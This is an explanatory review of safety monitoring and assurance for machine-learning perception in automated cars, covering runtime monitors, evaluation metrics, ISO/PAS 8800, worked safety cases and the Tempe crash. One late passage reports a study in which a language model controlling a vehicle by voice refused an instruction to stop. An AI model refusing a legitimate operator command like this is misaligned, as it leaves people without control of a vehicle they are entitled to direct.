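*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys the available methods. Most of them check for uncertainty, unfamiliar inputs, implausible changes over time or disagreement with another sensor.

The simplest uncertainty monitor rejects outputs with low confidence scores, but these scores are often poorly calibrated. A popular alternative is Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, and this method keeps it on during operation. The software runs the same image through the network several times and compares the results. Disagreement between runs indicates uncertainty, for example when a pedestrian appears in only 8 of 20. An ensemble instead compares the results of several separately trained networks.

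These methods suit ambiguous images, such as a distant person or someone in a black coat on an unlit road. They cannot catch an error on which all the runs agree. If the labels leave out people under umbrellas, every network trained on those labels may miss such people with high confidence. Running a network 20 times within a tenth of a second also takes a lot of computing power. According to Ferreira and colleagues, the available approximations are either still too slow or not reliable enough for safety-critical systems.

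Monitors for unfamiliar inputs compare each new image with the training data. Some check simple properties such as brightness. Others use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder is trained only on the training images, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the new image is unusual. A third kind of monitor records the range of values in the detector's own layers during training and flags any value outside it.

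Brightness and contrast can reveal fog or a faulty camera, but not an umbrella, because the image as a whole looks normal. The detector's internal values might reveal the umbrella. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) checks whether the features that the model relies on are present, since they can be absent even when the image looks valid and the output is confident. But a monitor that detects only unfamiliar inputs will accept an ordinary daylight image in which the detector makes a mistake.

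Plausibility checks apply rules about how objects behave over time. For example, a pedestrian should not vanish in the middle of the road, and a bounding box should not flicker on and off. These rules catch brief dropouts and ghost detections. They also catch a long miss if the detector had found the person beforehand, but not if it never found the person, because there is then no earlier detection to contradict.

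A second sensor is the most direct way to find that person. If lidar returns show an upright shape in the lane and the camera detector reports nothing there, the monitor raises an alarm, whether the fault is in the camera, the labels or the training data. Ferreira and colleagues consider such comparisons very powerful, but mainly for tasks that involve geometry. Lidar can confirm that something is standing in the lane, but it cannot verify a speed limit read from the camera image. Heavy rain can impair both sensors, and darkness can impair a second camera along with the first.

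### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Researchers usually score monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs by how well they separate two datasets. For example, they might train a model on photographs of animals and vehicles, add pictures of house numbers, and count how many of those the monitor rejects. For safety, the monitor should reject the images the model gets wrong, which may not be the same images.

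Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested how much this difference matters. They simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs by using the dataset labels to reject every unfamiliar image and accept every familiar one. They did this for 27 combinations of datasets, using two neural networks for each.

The perfect detector caught a median of less than 93 percent of the model's errors when the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object. It caught a smaller share when they were corrupted or adversarial, meaning deliberately altered to mislead the model. All the errors it missed were on familiar images.

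The perfect detector also rejected many correct outputs. In one example, doubling the brightness of the images reduced a model's accuracy from 93.7 to 80.4 percent. A monitor that flags all these images as unfamiliar rejects about four correct outputs for every wrong one.

The choice of score also changed which of six real monitors looked best. Outside-the-Box, which records the range of a network's internal values, clearly caught the most errors but had no such lead at separating datasets. A team that chose its monitor from the usual published scores could therefore pick one that catches fewer errors.

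These experiments used small images and classifiers rather than road scenes and object detectors. The 93 percent also depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains, and it could be much lower on the road. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are unfamiliar, and the model fails on all of them and on 2 percent of the familiar ones. A monitor that flagged every unfamiliar input and no others would then catch only about a third of the errors.

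Guérin and colleagues also suggest an easy improvement, which is to teach the monitor what is normal using only the training images that the model gets right. The gain was small, with Outside-the-Box catching 77 percent of errors instead of 75 percent at about the same precision. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) likewise points out that training data often contain images that the model gets wrong.

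### Safety gained, hazard left, availability lost

Joris Guérin also led the work on a better way to score monitors. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, compare a system with its monitor, the same system without it, and an ideal system whose perception is always right. They give each a safety score *S* and a mission score *M*, which measures how well it does its job, and average over the test cases:

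Safety Gain (*SG*) = *S*(with monitor) − *S*(without monitor)

Residual Hazard (*RH*) = *S*(ideal) − *S*(with monitor)

Availability Cost (*AC*) = *M*(without monitor) − *M*(with monitor)

In the simplest version, every output is either right or wrong. *SG* is then the share of all cases in which the monitor rejects a wrong output, *RH* the share in which it accepts one, and *AC* the share in which it rejects a correct one. Diagnostic coverage follows directly:

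*DC* = *SG* / (*SG* + *RH*)

Coverage does not include the availability cost, so a monitor that rejects everything has perfect coverage.

The team tried the measures on several tasks. In two of them, they scored the same monitor first by individual errors and then by what happened to the whole system:

| Task | What the score counts | *SG* | *RH* | *AC* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian ahead | Frames with detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
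| Pedestrian ahead | Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone landing | Unsafe landing zones | 0.805 | 0.195 | not used |
| Drone landing | The zone finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | not used |

For the pedestrian task, a simulated car drove along a city street until someone stepped out from between parked cars. The team ran this 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and image noise. The monitor checked the contrast of the image and the consistency of the boxes, and any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

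The monitor scores well on individual frames, with 76 percent coverage and false alarms in only 6.5 percent of frames. But it prevented only about four of the eight collisions, and the car lost 80 percent of its driving time, probably because a single alarm ends the run. At that false-alarm rate, a run of 220 frames would contain about 14 false alarms if the car kept going.

Even the four prevented collisions may overstate the monitor's value. Some may have been prevented because a false alarm had already stopped the car, rather than because the monitor detected an error. The simulation also lets the car stop instantly.

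The drone had to find a place for an emergency landing. Its monitor examined each possible zone at full resolution and rejected any that contained a road or a building. The monitor removed 80 percent of the hazard when the team scored zones separately, but only about a third when they scored the place where the drone would land. False alarms can also be dangerous, because if the monitor rejects a safe zone, there may be no other, and the drone then opens its parachute wherever it is.

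Salvi and colleagues used the same measures to benchmark a monitor for their stopped-car scenario. They say a detector should ideally be reliable throughout its restricted ODD and need no monitor. But the car would still need monitoring to detect when it enters an excluded condition, such as a dark city street.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

In a more recent experiment, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied the measures to a detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They combined three monitors:

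- A flight monitor checks that the aircraft's position and angles are within the limits of the ODD.
- An image monitor compares brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) with the training images.
- A feature monitor checks whether the detector's internal values for each box resemble those of correct detections.

The detector was wrong on 20.2 percent of 2,212 ordinary synthetic images. Together, the monitors caught 48 percent of these errors, but they also rejected 39 percent of the images the detector got right. This is not much better than rejecting images at random. The detector was still wrong on about 18 percent of the images the monitors accepted.

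The team then corrupted the images without changing the flight data. The following table, calculated from their results, gives the share of wrong outputs that each monitor rejected, then the share of correct outputs. A useful monitor must reject a much larger share of wrong outputs than of correct ones.

| Images | Detector wrong | Image monitor | Feature monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
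| Medium fog | 26% | 76% / 79% | 22% / 12% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Medium noise | 60% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 37% |

The last row clearly shows the detector and its monitor failing together. Noise tripled the detector's error rate and reduced the feature monitor's coverage from 20 to 6 percent. Dario and colleagues explain that such monitors depend on the model and so are sensitive to whatever disturbs it. Another likely reason is that the feature monitor examines the detector's boxes, so it has no box to examine when the detector misses a runway.

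The image monitor caught every error in the noisy images because it rejected all of them. That may be the right response to a broken camera. But it also rejected nearly every image with light noise, although the detector was still right about 68 percent of them.

Dario and colleagues deliberately chose simple monitors. They also counted a detection as wrong if its overlap with the true runway was below 0.7, so some of the errors may be harmless. They still conclude that the monitors reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems. Guérin and his colleague Jérémie Guiochet co-wrote this paper, the survey and both 2022 papers, so much of the criticism of current monitors comes from one group of collaborators.

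### How many false alarms can a car tolerate?

Hazardous errors are rare, so most of a monitor's alarms will be false even if its false alarm rate is low. Suppose 0.1 percent of frames contain a hazardous error, and a monitor catches 90 percent of these while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the other frames. In an hour at ten frames a second, it catches about 32 hazardous frames and raises about 360 false alarms. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove many of the false alarms but also delay the reaction to a real error.

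Current monitors can be far from a false alarm rate of 1 percent. *TRIM* (2026) presents a monitor for 3D object detectors that follows a network's internal values over several frames. Its false alarm rate rises steeply with the share of errors it has to catch:

| Errors caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | over 90% |

To reach the 90 percent coverage in the opening calculation, this monitor would raise an alarm in nearly two thirds of the cases without an error. Looking at several frames helps only a little. In one comparison, using eight frames instead of one lowered the false alarm rate at 95 percent coverage from 83 to 77 percent.

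*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) reports much better figures for a framework called FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment). Engineers write a safety rule in a formal language, and software turns it into a monitor, a small program that checks the detector's output. The rule in their test required an object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres to have a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames. The monitor needed less than 0.1 percent of the detector's computing time.

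Yang and Wang ran 200 simulated driving scenarios. In 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms, but they calculate that the actual rate could be as high as 3.6 percent of runs. If a run lasts a minute, that is about two false alarms an hour. They give no false alarm count for the difficult scenarios, where false alarms are most likely.

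The 94 percent detection rate mostly measures how well the monitor applies its own rule, not how many dangerous errors it would catch, because Yang and Wang defined a failure as a violation of that rule. In one of these failures, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian on the pavement, and the detector's confidence fell to 0.6 for three frames. A tracker would probably have kept following the pedestrian through those frames.

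In a more serious failure, glare made the detector lose a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because the detector had found the person earlier. In the two failures the monitor missed, the detector had classified a pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that a real pedestrian must not receive the label "statue". But a monitor that receives only the detector's output cannot check this rule, because that output does not show which objects are real pedestrians. It would need another source of information, such as a second sensor.

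### After the alarm

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the car does in response. Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies cover raising the alarm but not the response. The usual responses are to hand control to a human driver, which is hazardous if there is little time, or to brake hard, which may be unsafe on a motorway. Switching to a simpler controller works well in other fields but is difficult here because the simpler controller also needs the pedestrians' locations.

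False alarms are less disruptive when the system reacts to them mildly. If a monitor cannot distinguish a car from a truck, the software can label the object "vehicle" and carry on. A car can also slow down instead of stopping. Slowing from 36 to 25 km/h roughly halves its braking distance, and a passenger might hardly notice.

To include a monitor in a safety argument, engineers need a figure for its coverage. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that this is hard to obtain for unfamiliar inputs. Ordinary data are enough to measure the false alarm rate, but nobody has a representative sample of everything a system was not designed for. The paper therefore argues for checks whose effect engineers can estimate. In its example, a component is approved only for Germany, and half of all uses outside its intended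 scope happen because the vehicle has left the country. If the vehicle detects this 99 percent of the time, the coverage is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, with the other half counted as undetected.

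## What do standards and completed safety cases look like?

A safety case has to connect separate pieces of evidence, such as a miss rate, a list of triggering conditions and the coverage of a monitor, to a claim about the vehicle. For learned components in cars, the main guide to doing this is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). A PAS, or "publicly available specification", needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard, so ISO can publish it sooner.

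### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies, to the parts of a vehicle that use AI. Developers start with the safety requirements that the vehicle's safety analysis has assigned to the AI system. They refine these into testable requirements using a causal model of errors similar to Burton's chain from a gap in the training data to an unsafe action. Each refined requirement must trace back to a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of an insufficiency.

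Richard Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, lists the obligations for each phase of development in a guide for BSI, the British standards body (Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*). They include:

| Phase | What developers must do |
|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Justify the refined requirements, and report any part of the input space where the system does not meet them |
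| Design | Justify the choice of AI technology, and assess differences between the development computer and the one in the car |
| Data | Look for gaps in the datasets that could lead to a violated safety requirement, find their causes and specify countermeasures |
| Testing | Give every test case a pass or fail criterion, and test the component both alone and in the integrated system |

After release, developers collect data from the field and periodically re-evaluate the safety argument.

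The duty to report unmet requirements matters because it prevents developers from quietly lowering them. If a detector meets its requirements only in light fog, its developers have to tell the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who can add another sensor or exclude dense fog from the ODD.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not set a maximum miss rate. According to its introduction, the uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements on the product. The document has a section on designing metrics and thresholds and an annex of typical performance metrics, but each project team has to choose its own values and argue for them. ISO also leaves hazard and risk analysis to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving. Nearly all modern detectors are deep neural networks, but ISO states that the document covers the principles of machine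 learning without detailing specific methods such as these.

### The next editions

ISO plans to replace the specification with a series of full international standards. It marked the specification "to be revised" on 10 February 2026 and has abandoned two earlier proposals for a specification in parts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will contain general requirements for any kind of AI, which later parts can refine for machine learning. Both are newly registered projects, with a listed date of 7 October 2026, so the final texts are probably years away. A technical report with automotive examples is also in preparation, with a project start date of June 2026, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

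Outside the car industry, the closest equivalent is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It classifies AI technologies by how far existing safety standards can cover them. Engineers can show that a model is compatible with functional safety requirements if a known scientific relationship links its inputs to its outputs. This is hard to show without such a relationship, as with a pedestrian detector, since no equation describes what a pedestrian looks like. TR 5469 also warns that training on more and more observed cases can bias a model towards common situations and away from rare but critical ones.

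A technical report sets no mandatory requirements, according to the certification company Nemko. The report's successor, the technical specification TS 22440, will have three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the first part as a project in May 2024. The comment period on a committee draft of the examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026. Engineers are supposed to use TS 22440 together with their own industry's functional safety standards, so a car manufacturer will probably still work mainly from the road-vehicle series.

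### A stop sign, from the vehicle to the detector

Hawkins's guide follows one component, a traffic-sign detector for a car on British roads, through a single round of the ISO/PAS 8800 process. It does not cover every requirement, but the example shows how the parts of the process fit together and where they don't.

The work starts with the vehicle. A safety analysis decides how many stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles. Dividing by the number of stop signs the car will meet over that distance gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera records each sign in many frames, so the system architect also specifies how many of those frames must contain a detection before the car can respond safely. The car's top speed and its braking on a bad road determine how far away the detection has to happen. Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

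- SR1: the component detects stop signs on the car's planned path, in their correct location, in 95 percent of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: where there is no stop sign, the component shall not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame".
- SR3: the component places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

Each requirement addresses a hazard. A car that misses a stop sign may drive into a junction, and a car that stops for a sign that does not exist may be hit from behind. A car that misjudges a sign's position may brake on the motorway for a sign that applies only to exiting vehicles.

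The 80 metres are easy to check, since a car braking comfortably at 3 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 79 km/h. The 95 percent is harder to assess because Hawkins does not publish how many missed signs the analysis allowed, or the calculation that converts that number into a share of frames.

A hypothetical example shows why the calculation matters. Suppose the car is allowed to miss one stop sign per 1,000 miles and encounters 200 in that distance, so it can miss at most 0.5 percent of them. A detector that sees 95 percent of signs in every frame and never sees the rest satisfies SR1, but it would miss ten signs in 1,000 miles. This mismatch arises because SR1 is measured per frame, while the vehicle-level limit is set per sign. Measuring performance per sign, much as BMW's framework measures it per encounter, would avoid the problem.

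SR2 is ambiguous. If it means that the detector must be right in more than 99 percent of frames, it allows the detector to report a false stop sign in up to 1 percent of them, or 360 an hour at ten frames a second. If it prohibits only false detections with a confidence above 99 percent, it sets no limit on false detections at 98 percent.

### Does an mAP of 0.90 satisfy the three requirements?

Hawkins next combines the three requirements into one that machine-learning engineers can use directly. It requires the detector's mean average precision (mAP) for stop signs to be at least 0.90. He chooses mAP because it reflects recall, precision and box placement. He states that the developers must justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3, but he does not include that justification.

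There cannot be one for SR1. Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of the labelled stop signs with no false positives, and never finds the other 10 percent at any confidence threshold. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and zero beyond that, so its average precision is 0.90 (with only one class, mAP equals average precision). The detector passes, although it misses twice as many signs as SR1 allows. A second detector that finds 95 percent of the signs with a constant precision of 0.9 has an average precision of 0.855 and fails, although it meets the 95 percent that SR1 requires.

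Precision cannot exceed 1, so average precision cannot exceed the highest recall the detector reaches. Requiring an average precision of at least 0.95 would therefore guarantee that the detector can find at least 95 percent of the signs, but possibly only at a confidence threshold too low to use in a car. It would be simpler to keep the requirements separate and measure recall, false positives and position errors at the confidence threshold the car will use.

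The position requirement has a similar problem, because mAP measures the overlap of boxes in the image and SR3 is in metres. For a sign 75 centimetres wide and 40 metres away, a predicted box 25 centimetres too far to one side has an IoU of 0.5, so the common threshold of 0.5 easily enforces the sideways limit of 1.2 metres. But the same threshold allows large errors in distance. A box that is 29 percent too narrow and too short also has an IoU of 0.5, and software that infers distance from the size of the box would place the sign nearly 57 metres away.

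Hawkins recognises that developers have to convert between the two measures, and asks them to show that any box that violates the overlap limit also violates the distance requirement. The argument requires the reverse, that any box that violates the distance requirement also violates the overlap limit. Otherwise a detector can pass the overlap test while putting signs in the wrong place.

### German signs for a British car

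A second machine-learning requirement extends the mAP of 0.90 to four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. Hawkins uses these two requirements to derive requirements for the relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness of the data. For example, each box must contain the entire sign, even if something hides part of it.

The dataset consists of about 52,000 camera images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign. One requirement is that the images show only signs found on British roads, so the team removed images of other signs. This satisfies the requirement as worded, but the dataset still lacks British signs that Germany doesn't use. Germans also drive on the right, so most signs in the images are on the opposite side of the road from where the car will encounter them in Britain.

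A balanced dataset should have the same number of samples for every sign in the British regulations, so the team merged the rare wildlife warnings into one class and discarded surplus speed-limit signs.

Completeness requires the data to represent every viable combination of conditions. The six conditions have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. If each of the 43 classes needed an example of each combination, the team would need 74,304 images, more than the whole dataset contains. Some combinations will not occur in reality, but one image per combination would hardly be enough for those that do. The team found too few images with heavy rain. It added synthetic images to the dataset, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare. People then checked a random sample of the AI-generated images.

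The developers started from a network in an automated lorry and trained many candidate models. From those that met both mAP requirements on the internal test data, they chose the one with the best compromise between misses and false positives, given how each kind of error would affect the vehicle. This sensibly restores some of the information about consequences that the move to mAP removed.

People outside the development team assembled the final test set. They added images at the extremes of each condition and combinations that human drivers find difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. A method called DeepCert then measured how much artificial haze the chosen model tolerates. The model's mAP stayed at or above 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5.

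The fog test's stated aim was to show that the model spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The published result does not show this, because it includes no human drivers and does not convert a haze level of 0.5 into metres of visibility. DeepCert was also designed for image classifiers, which name the object in a picture but do not have to find it. The dataset's size and 43 classes match a well-known public collection of German signs, in which each picture shows little more than a single sign. If the test used those pictures, it measured how well the model names signs rather than how well it detects them.

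Hawkins assembles the results into a safety argument with five parts: the allocated safety requirements, the machine-learning requirements, the data, the choice of model and the final tests. Its weakest point is the step from the safety requirements to the machine-learning requirements. All the later evidence supports the claim that the detector's mAP is at least 0.90, so better data or more thorough tests cannot fix the argument if 0.90 is the wrong requirement. Hawkins presents the example as a single iteration and expects a real project to revisit each step. A team might respond to a poor fog result by restricting the car to lighter fog.

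### The method behind the example

The five parts closely follow an earlier method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at York published in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, or AMLAS. It has six stages, in which engineers define the scope of the argument, set the machine-learning requirements, manage the data, train the model, verify it, and integrate it into the larger system. For each stage, AMLAS describes the activities and documents engineers need and provides a template for the matching part of the safety argument. The templates are diagrams with a claim at the top, supporting claims below it and evidence at the bottom.

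AMLAS makes it hard to skip a step without anyone noticing, but engineers cannot use it to determine whether a threshold is right. Like ISO/PAS 8800, it assumes that the safety process for the whole system has already produced the component's safety requirements.

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), an early trial of this approach, required the detector to identify people on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. This distance can be checked in the same way as the 80 metres for stop signs. A car braking gently at 2 m/s² can stop within 50 metres from about 51 km/h.

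The team used JAAD, a public dataset of driving videos, to examine how such a requirement should shape the training data and the model. They focused on requirements, data and training, so the study is better evidence about how to begin a safety case than how to complete one.

### SMIRK: a complete case for a simulated road

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system, and published both the software and the complete safety case for its learned component. Few published safety cases let outsiders check as much.

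SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. When radar detects an object that the car is about to hit, a YOLOv5 detector checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian, and an autoencoder rejects images that are unlike the training data. The ODD is deliberately small, essentially a straight country road in daylight and good weather. The images also come from the simulator, which supplies the ground truth automatically because it tracks each pedestrian's position.

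The detector has to meet these performance requirements:

- It identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93 percent.
- It misses no more than 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It produces no more than one false positive per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
- In 99 percent of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image.
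- It places pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position.
- It processes at least ten images a second.

The requirement on sequences is an improvement on a per-frame miss rate. If a detector misses 7 percent of frames at random, only about 96 percent of its five-frame sequences contain at most one miss. To reach 99 percent, it would need a miss rate of about 3.3 percent. A detector that always misses 5 percent of pedestrians would fail too, because every sequence with one of those pedestrians contains five misses. A detector that always misses 1 percent of pedestrians could still meet the requirement.

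Borg and colleagues adapted several of these requirements from the crossing study. They took the 93 percent from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, not from SMIRK's own hazard analysis. They then checked by experiment that it suited SMIRK, first in a feasibility study and later by testing the whole system. System tests can show that a car with such a detector brakes well enough in the simulated scenarios, but they do not establish the highest acceptable miss rate.

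Borg and colleagues broke SMIRK's test results down by subgroup, such as distance and whether the pedestrian was a man, a woman or a child. However, results on simulated children show little about how a detector would perform on real ones. The team presents SMIRK as a demonstrator for a minimal ODD and does not propose it for use on the road. They also found that ISO 21448 and AMLAS provide only high-level guidance, so engineers have to work out the details for each case.

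### A national project

The largest of these efforts was KI Absicherung ("AI assurance"), a publicly funded German project that ran from 2019 to 2022. Volkswagen led a group of car manufacturers, suppliers and research institutes, which chose pedestrian detection as their shared task and created synthetic street scenes with detailed labels. They also developed methods for measuring and reducing the weaknesses of neural networks, and a strategy for combining the results in a safety argument. Machine-learning and safety specialists worked together on the same detector problems, cooperation that the National Academies committee later found lacking in research.

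Burton, Hellert and colleagues (2022) describe this kind of argument in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Perception Functions*. They combine the same four kinds of evidence as Burton's own paper, and treat deriving suitable acceptance criteria for the learned function as a separate challenge. The project therefore produced methods and a way to organise evidence, rather than a detector approved for the road or a miss rate that other manufacturers could adopt.

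### Distances come from physics, error rates mostly do not

The thresholds in these cases have quite different origins:

| Case | Threshold | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| BSI stop signs | 80 metres | Top speed and worst-case braking |
| BSI stop signs | 95 percent of frames | Vehicle-level analysis, but without a published calculation |
| BSI stop signs | mAP of 0.90 | A chosen compromise between the three requirements, without a derivation |
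| Crossing study | 50 metres | The car's need to stop before the crossing |
| SMIRK | 93 percent accuracy | An example in AMLAS, then experiments |
| SMIRK | Ten images a second | Faster processing would hardly shorten the stopping distance |

Engineers can derive distances and reaction times from the car's speed and braking force. To derive an error rate, they also need to know how often each dangerous situation occurs, how misses cluster and how many misses end in a collision. None of the three cases publishes a calculation that covers all these factors. No case openly lowers a threshold until the model passes, but SMIRK's 93 percent threshold comes closest to depending on what the model can do, because feasibility tests helped to confirm it.

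The thresholds can still be useful, because a project needs a provisional number before it can collect data. Testing may show that the number is too strict or too lenient. But it would be a mistake to present such a number in the final safety case as though the hazard analysis had produced it.

### Who divides up the vehicle's target?

Werling and colleagues consider this gap a fault in the standards themselves. ISO/PAS 8800 relies on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for measurable targets for the AI component. But Werling and colleagues argue that, for cars at Level 3 and above, those two standards do not explain how to derive such targets from the vehicle's acceptable risk.

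Under ISO 26262, engineers are supposed to correct every error they identify. They can do this for a fault in the braking code but not for every error a detector makes. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and place them within a metre of their true distance. If engineers test any current system hard enough, they will find cases that violate this requirement. They can make such cases rarer but cannot eliminate them. ISO 26262 has no good way to handle the errors that remain, unless they come from random hardware failures. ISO 21448 allows for such errors, but it barely mentions the statistical methods needed to divide the vehicle's risk limit among its components.

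At Levels 0 to 2, the driver can correct the system's mistakes, and engineers can make this easier, for example by limiting the steering force of a lane-keeping system. A criterion such as one failure in 1,000 hours may then be acceptable, and about 3,000 hours of driving without a failure would demonstrate it at 95 percent confidence. BMW's Level 3 system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. Because the driver can't take over immediately, the perception component has to meet a much stricter target, which is too strict to verify by test driving alone.

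One reply is that ISO deliberately excludes hazard and risk analysis from ISO/PAS 8800 and treats them as tasks for the whole vehicle. A document about AI components probably should not decide how many crashes are tolerable. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to report unmet requirements, so the vehicle's engineers can revise the initial division of the target if it was poor. ISO/TS 5083 includes an annex that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving.

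This answers the complaint about scope, but dividing the work succeeds only if someone does the other part. The BSI example supports Werling and colleagues, since its detailed work begins after the vehicle-level analysis and omits the numbers that analysis should supply. Their framework and ISCaP both show that engineers can divide the target, although both rely on independence assumptions that are hard to verify. The main gap is therefore the lack of a requirement to use such a method and to publish, or at least record, the calculation. Werling and colleagues have an interest in pointing out this gap because they offer a framework to fill it, but they also build on ISO/PAS 8800 and share its emphasis on data and tools.

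A component can also receive no safety target. ISO 26262 rates each hazard by how severe it is, how often the situation occurs and how well a driver can control it. Hazards below the lowest safety level are rated QM, for "quality management", which means ordinary quality control is enough. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) warn that some engineers wrongly conclude that QM components cannot cause hazards.

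A team at the chip company Qualcomm analysed a Level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The perception component has to recognise whether the road is suitable. If it mistakenly accepts an unsuitable road, drivers may let go when they still need to steer. The ISO 26262 analysis rated this hazard QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. The ISO 21448 analysis found that it could cause severe injuries and that drivers could normally, but not always, control it.

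Abbaspour and colleagues assumed, rather than calculated, that the remaining risk was too high, so their example shows how the two ratings can differ but not how often they do. They propose also assessing QM components under ISO 21448, and applying ISO/PAS 8800 to those that contain AI. That seems right for perception, because a detector with no fault in its hardware or code can still misjudge a road. Under this approach, a company can find the hazard using existing standards, provided it does not stop after the first rating.

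### When the manufacturer did not train the model

ISO/PAS 8800 expects developers to control a model's data, training and tests. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, June 2026) examines what happens when a car manufacturer instead uses a general-purpose large language model trained by another company. The team, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, concluded that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for such models.

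One study tested Talk2Drive, open-source software that lets people control a vehicle by voice. A speech recogniser transcribes the command, and a language model turns it into a short program that operates the vehicle. The study compared four models on 30 spoken commands, ten each for motorways, junctions and parking. Some models responded in less than 0.1 seconds, but some that did better on other tasks took many seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 42 metres in three seconds. The models also made consistent errors in the programs they wrote, and one model refused an instruction to stop.

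The refusal concerns what ISO/PAS 8800 calls value alignment, meaning that a system's behaviour matches human values and expectations. The document covers this in a few short sections and suggests methods such as adversarial testing, reward modelling and value specification. Feakins and colleagues point out that reward modelling, which adjusts a model through further training, takes many resources and is generally a task for the company that built the model. A manufacturer can specify values by giving the model written instructions, but nobody has shown that this is reliable enough for a safety-critical vehicle function. If the manufacturer never sees the training data, it also cannot trace them back to safety requirements in the way Hawkins's team did for traffic signs.

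These tests show that such failures exist, but the team does not claim to measure how often they would happen in everyday driving. Smaller or faster models might solve the delay problem, and developers could use the same safety argument to assess them. ISO also intends the general requirements in its new series to support extensions to new AI methods. Until those extensions exist, a manufacturer building a pedestrian detector on someone else's general-purpose vision model would face the same difficulty with the data requirements.

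## What do failures on public roads show about the two approaches?

Two US agencies publish much of what outsiders know about failures of automated cars. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes to find their causes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and publishes the reports that companies file when they recall a vehicle or its software. The recall form has a field headed "Description of the cause". This field is blank in four of the five robotaxi recalls below, and in the fifth it repeats the description of the defect. Other parts of the filings reveal only some of the causes.

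### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian with the wrong label

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. The software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

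| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
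| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

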